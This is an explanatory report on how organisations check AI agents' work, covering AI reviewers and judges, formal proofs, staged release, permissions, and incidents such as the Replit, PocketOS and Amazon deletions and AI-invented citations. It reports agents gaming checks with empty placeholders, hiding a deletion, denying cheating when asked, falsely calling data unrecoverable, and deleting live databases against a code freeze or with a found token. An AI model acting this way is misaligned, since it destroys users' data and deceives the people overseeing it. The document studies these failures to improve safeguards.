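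An AI reviewer still has to know or guess the rule. If the shop attaches the finance team's policy, the reviewer may well notice that an equal split contradicts it. Without the policy, it can at most question the equal split, judging it by a guess about what shops usually want. A developer can confirm any fault it reports, but the shop learns little from a review that finds nothing unless it knows how often the reviewer misses faults.

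Monperrus makes the strongest claim for AI reviewers in *The End of Code Review*, which argues that they should replace compulsory human review of routine changes. He argues that people approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives an appearance of assurance while the review queue grows. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

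The criticism of human review fits the experiments described earlier, in which people missed most silent defects. There is less evidence that AI does better. Monperrus relies partly on benchmarks that measure whether agents can fix reported faults, which is a different skill from noticing unreported ones. The first item on his list of future research is a comparison of how many defects agents and human reviewers find.

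#### What the pull-request data show

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues studied agents' pull requests on GitHub. Projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on (127 of 281), compared with 68% of those that only people had commented on (804 of 1,176). The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should support human reviewers and can't replace them.

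That conclusion may be right, but merge rates don't establish it. A reviewer who finds more defects could well cause fewer merges. Projects may also leave their less promising changes to the AI. AI-only pull requests were twice as likely to still be open (20%, compared with 10%), which could mean that nobody was paying attention to them.

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked at the 98 AI-reviewed changes that projects had closed without merging. In 59 of these, no more than 30% of the AI's comments contained words associated with important problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor performance. The researchers infer that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. But they didn't score the comments on merged changes, which may have been just as noisy. An earlier analysis they cite found that developers addressed 60% of human reviewers' comments but only between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI reviewers'.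 Developers do ignore some correct comments, and newer AI reviewers are probably better, but the size of the gap suggests that many of the AI comments weren't worth acting on.

Even a good AI reviewer can raise more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect, and the reviewer flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound changes. It will raise 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about seven in ten warnings will be wrong. Developers who learn to ignore warnings will ignore some of the correct ones too.

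To choose a reviewer sensibly, a company needs to measure both rates on changes whose defects it already knows. It can't work out either one from merge rates or comment counts. He and colleagues studied a company that expanded automated review as AI-written code became dominant, and found that its revert rate stayed flat. This is better evidence that such reviewers help in practice, though it doesn't isolate their contribution.

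### AI judges that score outputs

An AI judge gives a score or verdict that software can act on without a person. The shop could have a model rate each customer reply from 1 to 10 and send only those rated 8 or higher. Somebody has to write the criteria and mark a set of examples, and the usual test of the judge is how often its results match those marks.

High agreement can be misleading when most outputs are good. In an example based on figures in Jarmak, a judge and an expert each mark 100 outputs. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and each passes 5 that the other fails. They agree on 90% of the outputs, but the judge passes 5 of the 10 that the expert fails. Because each passes 90 outputs, they would agree on about 82% even if they chose which 90 to pass at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

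Small samples also make the judge's catch rate hard to measure. If 2% of the shop's replies are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain about two faulty ones, so a single miss changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak proposes testing the judge on more known defects than would turn up naturally, then correcting the results for the extra defects.

An AI judge is easier to test when a written policy determines the right answer, as it does for refunds. When experts disagree about what makes an output good, as they may about a business strategy, the company has no agreed scores to compare with the judge's. An AI judge is therefore a reasonable first check on whether a customer email is complete, but a poor choice for deciding alone whether a strategy is sound.

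### Why two reviewers may be little better than one

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the second might miss 60% of what the first missed, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. For 1,000 defects:

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
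|---|---|---|
| First reviewer misses | 200 | 200 |
| Second reviewer misses | 200 | 200 |
| Both miss | 40 | 120 |

Three times as many defects get through in the second column as in the first, but testing each reviewer alone would not reveal this difference. To measure the overlap in what they miss, a company has to give both reviewers the same known defects and count those that neither catches. Even when the reviewers miss many of the same defects, the second reviewer is still useful because it stops 80 of the 200 that the first let through.

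The errors of different models probably overlap less than those of two copies of one model, which is why the blogger paddo sought a second opinion on changes that Claude had passed. Giving the reviewer a separate session without the author's reasoning, as Sumner did, may also help. But neither measure gives the reviewer information that the author lacked. If no model has the finance policy when it reviews the refund change, the overlap for this error could be close to 100% whatever models the shop uses.

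*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that verification should compare what happened with the goal and the rules, and not merely ask the same model whether it succeeded. For the shop, that means comparing the refunds the new code produces with finance's worked examples. Monperrus's plan depends on independent AI reviewers, and he lists failures that agents share as another question for research.

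### Agents that game the check

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work properly. Researchers call this reward hacking, because it arises when training rewards a model for a high score and the model finds an unintended way to get one. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. When functions would not compile during the Bun translation, some agents replaced them with empty placeholders. The number of compiler errors fell, but the functions no longer did anything. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions.

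Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this. Its researchers run each model through 25 scenarios and report the average share of runs in which it cheated:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
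| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. A check that measured only free space would have passed the agent's work.

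These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat at a particular company. The rates differ enough between models to matter when a deployer chooses one. Even at 0.8%, an agent would cheat in about eight of 1,000 similar tasks.

Asking an agent is a poor way to find out whether it cheated. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

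A deployer can make cheating harder by keeping the tests where the agent under review can't change them, as Shi and DiFranzo suggest. The deployer should also confirm that the tests ran, as Sumner did.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification can establish that a program has some property for every possible input. Someone first writes a specification, which states the property in precise mathematical language. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program satisfies the specification, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step.

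The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that formal proof is a better response to AI-written code than human review, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the agent try again. Nobody has to trust the model or read the proof. This is a big advantage over AI review, where a confident but mistaken reviewer can let a fault through.

Formal verification used to be too expensive for nearly everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude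 Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned these tests into specifications, so that Claude had to prove that no input up to a set size could cause a crash. In the process, the project found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

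The proofs for the 123 libraries cover only 239 test programs that call parts of the libraries, and only inputs under 64 megabytes, as EconoTimes explains in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also assume that a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and RISC-V processors matches the real systems. Most of the proofs are about crashes, memory errors and the programs' own built-in checks, so a library could have such a proof and still return the wrong number every time.

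Other teams have since extended this work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. In November, Google DeepMind went beyond crashes and proved security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That leaves people about one line to examine for every 250 the checker handles, though 26,000 lines is still a lot to get right.

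This changes what people need to check. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how the head of Claude Code had a model write a formal description of some of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 pull requests with fixes. They welcome the result but note that finding bugs this way does not show that the remaining code is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions behind it. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the refund example supports their point.

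Suppose the shop asks for a proof that the refunds for all the items in an order add up to what the customer paid, which seems a sensible requirement for a refund rule. The agent's equal split meets it, since £70 and £10 make £80, so the checker would accept a valid proof even though the rule is wrong.

A second property, that no refund is negative, would be more useful. If a customer bought the coat with a £5 pair of socks and got £20 off, the equal split would take £10 off the socks and refund minus £5 for them. A proof has to cover every order, so it would fail even if nobody had thought of this one, and the developer would have a good reason to ask finance how the discount should work. But an agent could instead repair the rule by setting negative refunds to zero and adjusting the other items, which would satisfy both properties and still refund £70 for the coat in the original order.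 To prevent that, the specification has to require discounts to be proportional to price, and only the finance team can say that this is the right rule.

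## What happened in cases where the check was missing or failed?

In the best-documented cases where an agent deleted something it shouldn't have, it had more access than its task needed, and no second person had to approve the deletion. Where AI put false material into a report or a court filing, people did check the work but missed the errors. These cases show how checks fail but not how often, because organisations rarely publish their successes and some failures go unnoticed.

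### Amazon's cost tool

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran.

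Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. Amazon would normally require a second person's approval, which could have stopped the deletion, but in this case the engineers didn't have to get it and went ahead without it.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that by default Kiro requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

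These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because an engineer can have too much access and an agent can then use it to do something drastic. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, though a person might not have chosen to. It is unclear from either account whether Kiro asked the engineer before it deleted anything. If it asked and the engineer agreed, one person's check failed, but if the engineer had let it run without asking, there was no check. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests there was no check, but Amazon's postmortem, which might confirm this, is an internal document.

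Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It says it added safeguards because it tries to learn from every incident, however small, but it probably would not have chosen this one if the missing approval had played no part.

The two sides also disagree about how many incidents there were. Employees described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the earlier incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, it then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier incident affected only an internal system, so the count may depend on whether internal incidents are included.

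### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out or see prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, had asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting about the problems. In his briefing note, he said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

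The note also linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, reported that someone deleted a reference to those changes before the meeting. Citing documents obtained by the broadcaster CNBC, Roytburg adds that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon disputed most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called reports of a new approval requirement false. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

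The accounts of the rule contradict each other, unless Treadwell announced something that Amazon later dropped or never meant as a formal requirement. So Amazon is a poor example of a company that requires senior sign-off, although The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and other coverage present the rule as fact.

The accounts of the outages are easier to reconcile because an "AI-assisted change" can include one that a person typed after taking an AI tool's advice, while "AI-written code" does not. A rule that applied only to AI-written code would not have prevented the wiki mistake. The engineer could have prevented it by checking the advice with whoever ran the system. A senior engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer knew the wiki was out of date.

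Amazon did not identify which outage began with the bad advice, so outsiders can't tell whether it disrupted shopping for six hours or hardly affected shoppers. The company updated its internal guidance. It maintains that the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted his live database. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

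Lemkin had good reason to refuse the deletion, but the agent didn't ask for his approval before carrying it out. His code freeze was only an instruction to a language model, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that "the rollback did work". The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", an explanation that many news stories repeated. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model generates such an explanation after the event, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

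Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the incident unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

Nine months later, a similar deletion affected PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the live database and its backups with a single command. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

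The data was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company. According to Mahmoud Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, the agent found an access token (a kind of password for programs) on disk and sent Railway's system a deletion request. Railway (2026) adds in its record of software changes that the token was on a developer's machine and worked for the whole account. Railway's system treated the request like one from any routine script. The company kept data deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately.

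Nobody had the chance to stop the deletion. Whoever left the token on the machine had given the agent the power to delete everything, presumably unintentionally. PocketOS and the rental firms bore the consequences of the outage, though Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

Railway already had evidence of the danger. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, another customer asked for help after losing a database the same way on 13 April, about two weeks before the PocketOS case became public. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned. Railway changed the system only after the PocketOS case, and its changelog gives an agent's deletion of a production database as the reason.

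### A government report with invented sources

People can also miss errors in AI-assisted writing, where no agent acts on its own. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the department's system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The A$440,000 report cited academic works that did not exist and attributed words to a court judgment that did not contain them, as Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*.

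Emails released by DEWR show that an official looked at the references and sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues" three days before the final report was due. Nine concerned broken links, most of which failed because of a stray space in the address, and three concerned page numbers. The official had evidently checked whether links worked, but the list contains nothing about whether the cited works existed or supported the text. The timetable allowed one day for DEWR's comments and one for Deloitte to deal with them.

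Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors after publication. The department passed a journalist's questions to Deloitte on 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date of the report. Some of the errors were easy to confirm. Deloitte had attributed one quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and the supposed author of two of the cited books said she had not written them. The department's files also contain a later check of each reference, with notes such as "Unable to find". A check like that takes patience but not much expertise, and either Deloitte or the department could have done it in July.

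DEWR had less reason to do so because it didn't know how Deloitte was using AI. It had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte later confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, wrote that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling the department that AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

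Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Its chief risk officer directed a review of the report. The firm then corrected the citations and reaffirmed all the report's findings and recommendations. The corrected methodology records the use of AI that the department had agreed to. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte did not mention that it had used AI for citations.

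According to NDTV, Rudge objected that Deloitte's corrections often replaced one invented reference with five or six new ones. If he is right, at least some of the original claims probably did not come from the sources cited for them, and correcting the footnotes would not show that the claims were sound.

### A law firm that had two safeguards

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had rules meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Its lawyers must finish two training modules before they can use generative AI. In that training, the firm tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". It also requires a general review of legal citations, whether or not anyone has used AI.

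In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Andrew Dietderich, a partner, told the judge that those who prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy. The citation review then missed the errors, Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports. Lawyers from the opposing firm found them, and the list of corrections filled three pages, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

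This is the clearest example of a human check that took place but failed. The reviewers had a duty to check the motion, the legal training to do it and the power to hold it back, and they could have looked up each citation. In the published passages, Dietderich did not explain why they missed so many errors. The short time available for an emergency motion may have contributed.

The defective motion embarrassed Sullivan & Cromwell, and the court and the opposing firm had to deal with it. The firm reviewed its other filings in the case, found no more errors that it attributed to AI, and began to consider stronger training and review. More training probably won't achieve much by itself, since the existing course already stressed the risk of invented citations. The firm could instead require a reviewer to attach the relevant page of each source. This would take longer, but it would let a partner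 see whether the reviewer had done the check.

An opponent in court has a professional reason to look for mistakes in a filing. Most AI-assisted work, such as an internal sales forecast or an agent's reply to a customer, has no opponent with a reason to check it.

### Patches that could not easily wait

In the cases so far, delaying release for a longer check would have done little harm compared with the harm a faulty release could cause. It is harder to decide how long to check a security patch, because attackers may exploit the flaw while its owner is still testing the fix.

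In November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages in the same week, and an internal communications system failed at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the banking and NSA failures to badly implemented patches. AI models had been finding software flaws faster than before, and technical teams were hurrying to fix them. It is unclear from the published accounts whether AI also wrote the patches, so the failures may have come from people rushing to fix the flaws AI had found.

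Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. But Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation and not the other systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

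Shah calls the outages a failure of implementation, while Steinhauer sees them as part of a necessary period of repair, like closing a cracked bridge to fix it before it collapses. He may be right that some disruption is worth it, but that depends on how serious the flaws were and how long a proper test would have taken. Outsiders can't judge this unless the banks and the NSA publish both details.

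### Missing checks, excessive access and failed checks

Missing checks, failed checks and excessive access need different remedies, though one incident can involve more than one of these problems. The last column gives the most plausible way to have prevented each failure, but these entries are partly guesswork.

| Case | Check before release | Access | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
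| Amazon's cost tool | No second approval; unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion | Broader than Amazon expected | A colleague who saw the planned deletion |
| Amazon's outdated wiki | Any review of the change is not public | An error could spread too far | Confirming the advice with the system's owner |
| Replit | The user asked for one, but the system did not enforce it | The agent could change live data | A freeze that blocked changes |
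| PocketOS | None | A token for the whole account | A narrower token, or a delay before deletion |
| Deloitte | Officials checked links and formatting | Not a factor | Looking up every source |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | A citation review missed the errors | Not a factor | Proof that someone had opened each source |
| November patches | Some teams lacked time for full tests | Unclear | More testing, with flaws left open for longer |

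The PocketOS deletion never went to a reviewer, so a stricter one would not have prevented it. Narrower permissions would not have helped Deloitte, because its staff were supposed to write and send the report.

The cases also differ in whether it makes sense to question a reviewer afterwards. Sullivan & Cromwell can ask its reviewers why they missed the false citations. PocketOS had no reviewer, so the useful questions are for whoever stored the token and for the people at Railway who let programs delete data without a delay. In the Amazon case, the person who granted the broad permissions has as much to explain as the engineer who used them.

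### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

Incident reports can't be used to calculate how often agents fail, because they include only some of the failures and don't count the attempts. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security, describes 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That number would be alarming out of a thousand tasks but low out of a billion.

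A rise in reported failures doesn't show that the failure rate is rising. A database of court filings with AI errors grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026). But lawyers were probably using AI more that year, and their opponents were probably looking harder for its mistakes. Suppose agents make 1 million changes in one year, 100 of them cause harm, and the press reports 10 of those. The next year they make 10 million changes, 500 cause harm, and the press reports 100. Public incidents have risen tenfold, but the failure rate has halved, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

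Incident reports, like counts of reverted code, leave out failures that nobody noticed. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, but the invented sources in Deloitte's report were found only because a specialist happened to read it. Even a visible failure may be reported only on a support forum, as happened with the Railway customer in April.

The reports also leave out checks that worked, since nothing breaks when a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a database. Researchers therefore can't use the reports to compare checked work with unchecked work, or to tell whether missing checks cause more harm than failed ones.

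In one survey, over half of UK firms said an AI agent had gone rogue and affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026). This suggests that far more goes wrong than outsiders hear about. But the figure doesn't show how often agents' work goes wrong, and respondents may differ on what "rogue" means.

Incident records can differ in how they describe even well-known cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit qualifies most of its account with "reportedly", a sensible precaution when much of the account comes from one customer's posts. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes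 TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* would be a striking case from outside software, but the public evidence for it is thin.

Companies also have an interest in how others classify an incident. A company that sells coding agents would rather blame access settings than the agent, while a customer who has lost data may prefer to blame the agent rather than the token on a developer's machine. Amazon's outages could add one, two or several entries to a database of AI failures, depending on whose definitions a researcher accepts.

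Better figures would have to come from organisations that record every attempt. With its new 48-hour delay on deletions, Railway could count how many deletions programs request and how many of those its customers reverse in time. If it could also tell agents from ordinary scripts, it could calculate the rate of regretted deletions for each, including those that nobody would have reported.

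## Which release practices from software engineering limit the damage?

Limited permissions and staged release probably reduce the damage most, because they limit the harm from an error even when no reviewer has noticed it. Both work best for software, since a team can restore the old version and try again. They do much less for an email, a payment or a published report. No study has measured how much harm each of these practices prevents on its own when agents do the work.

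### Who can release, and what an agent can reach

Services such as GitHub let a team protect its main branch, the copy of the code from which it makes releases. Nobody can merge a change into a protected branch until the required tests pass and the required reviewers approve it. Those reviewers may include the named owner of the affected code. This protection depends on keeping the list of owners up to date and letting very few people bypass the rules. An agent that runs with an administrator's credentials may also be able to bypass them.

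Jarmak distinguishes advisory review from a gate that can stop a release. Under advisory review, a change can still go out after a reviewer rejects it. A team can find out which one it has by rejecting a harmless change and checking whether it can still be merged.

Permissions limit how far the damage from an error can spread, which engineers call its blast radius. Jarmak points out that a warning in an agent's instructions doesn't reduce the blast radius. Backups offer little protection if the agent can delete them too, as happened at PocketOS. The shop's coding agent needs to open pull requests, but not to merge them or use the live payment account. The customer service agent needs to issue refunds, but the payment system could cap them at, say, £100 each and £1,000 a day. Determining what each task requires is a lot of work for a company with thousands of agents. Jarmak would extend an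 agent's authority one type of action at a time, so a good record of answering emails would not qualify it to issue refunds.

A separate test environment lets an agent try out its work without affecting customers. The environment needs its own data, credentials and dummy payment account. For agents that repair live systems, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends replaying past incidents with real measurements but simulated actions. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, acknowledges that test environments never quite match the live system, so some defects will still reach users.

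### Sorting a hundred changes a day

Suppose the shop's agents open 100 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review properly. Reviewing a day's changes would take about 33 hours, so the shop would need five full-time reviewers.

The alternative is to spend the time where a mistake would cost most. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recommends that teams "tier by risk, not by author". A configuration change might get an automatic check and a glance, while a change to payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns that system. The shop could sort its changes by asking two questions in order:

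| Question | Check | Changes a day | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it do something the shop can't undo, or does it touch payments, access rights or customers' data? | The system's owner and an expert in the subject, 40 minutes each | 5 | 6 h 40 min |
| If not, could it affect more than 1,000 customers before the shop undid it? | One reviewer, 20 minutes | 20 | 6 h 40 min |
| Neither | Automatic checks, and a person reads one in 15 for 20 minutes | 75 | 1 h 40 min |

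With these made-up but plausible numbers, the total falls from 33 hours to 15. The faulty refund rule goes in the top row because it touches payments, so someone from finance sees it. In exchange, 70 changes a day go out unread. If 2% of them are faulty, the shop releases about seven of these faulty changes in a five-day week.

A company can also turn such a rule into a score. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does this for agents that repair live systems:

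rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

An action's score is 1 − (B/Bmax) × (1 − r), where B is its estimated blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions considered in that incident, and r is how easily someone can reverse the action, from 0 to 1. Restoring an old configuration has an r of 0.90, and restarting a system has an r of 0.10. An action that scores at least 0.6 goes ahead automatically, and a person reviews the rest. A restart with 30% of the largest blast radius scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73 and goes ahead, while one with 80% scores 0.28 and waits for review.

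The formula's weakness is that it measures the blast radius only relative to the other options. If the worst option would affect a million users, a restart that affects 100,000 scores 0.91 and needs no approval. A deployer would be wise to add an absolute limit.

Meta has used risk sorting on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change at the company doubled in length in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Agents accounted for most of the growth in the number of changes. Meta uses a model to predict how likely each change is to cause an incident in the live system. In one example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of every 1,000 changes would cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes include 6 of them and the other 900 include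 4. An hour of review is therefore far more useful on the flagged changes, but another safeguard is needed to stop the four harmful changes that were not flagged.

Meta therefore also requires an AI reviewer to rate the change as safe with high confidence, and a person always reviews code covered by financial reporting law. Meta's main coding agent works from standard sets of instructions, one for each type of task. Changes made with a set can skip human review only if that set has gone 60 days without causing an incident, and each set has a daily limit. Approved changes then wait for a while so that a person can still reject them.

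The system has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and one fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. But the system selects changes that look safe, so they would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues say that the comparison does not establish cause and effect.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the new version first handles a small share of the traffic, called the canary. The release system compares the new version's results with the old version's, then widens the release or stops it. The team needs a way to split the traffic, a measurement that would reveal a fault, and a limit at which the system stops the release.

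Suppose a fault makes 2% of requests fail on a service that receives a million a day. If the team releases the new version to everyone and notices the fault a day later, 20,000 requests fail. If the team sends 1% of traffic to the new version for one hour, about 417 requests reach it (1,000,000 ÷ 24 × 0.01) and about 8 fail. That is 2,400 times fewer failures. The smaller share reduces them by a factor of 100, and the shorter time by a factor of 24. A team that released to everyone but stopped after an hour would have about 833 failures, so fast detection is valuable even without a canary release.

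Agents make canaries harder to schedule. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. One-hour canaries allow at most 24 releases a day, but the shop's agents produce 100 changes a day. The shop could put four or five changes in each release, but a failure would not show which change caused it. It could instead run each canary for about 14 minutes on 4% of traffic, which would produce the same 8 failures and so roughly the same evidence. These shorter canaries would miss faults that take longer to appear, or that appear only under heavy evening traffic.

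A canary can also miss an error if it receives too little of the traffic that triggers it. If the shop handles 2,000 returns a day, a canary that receives 1% of them for an hour will process less than one return on average, and the refund error occurs only when someone returns part of a discounted order. Even then, the faulty code would report success, so counting failed requests wouldn't reveal the error. The shop would have to compare the refund amounts with finance's worked examples.

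Deployers can release a new version of an agent in the same way. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes how the team behind a conversational assistant first ran the new system on copies of requests while the old one answered users. The team then gave the new system a little live traffic before expanding by region and language. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rolling back an agent when its pattern of tool use becomes unusual. For the shop, that might be a sudden rise in refunds.

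Some agents can revise their own instructions or memory. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would forbid such revisions during a canary release, because the team would then be watching a different version from the one it tested. It also calls for a stop condition set in advance and someone with explicit authority to stop the trial.

### What a rollback cannot undo

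With automatic rollback, the release system keeps the old version ready and restores it when errors pass the limit. The old version must still be able to read any data the new one has written, so changes to a database's structure need particular care. A change can also cause failures during its release, even if the finished design is sound. For example, if an agent deletes an old database column before every server has the new code, the site may fail for several minutes.

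A company needs compensating actions for effects that restoring the old code can't reverse, ideally planned before the release. The shop would need a list of the affected orders, a way to pay customers who received too little, and a decision on whether to ask the others to return £6.

Delaying an email or payment can leave time to cancel it, as Railway's 48-hour delay now does for deletions. The shop could hold each refund for an hour, but this helps only if a person or program checks the refund in that time. A daily cap on refunds limits the loss even without that check. The harm from published advice is harder to contain because readers may act on it before they see a correction.

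Staged release also relies on the same code serving everyone, so that results from the first 1% of users are evidence about the other 99%. An agent writes a different email to each customer, so reading the first few hundred emails from a new version tests the agent but does not check the emails it writes later. Many of these emails have no test, and a customer who receives bad advice may never complain.

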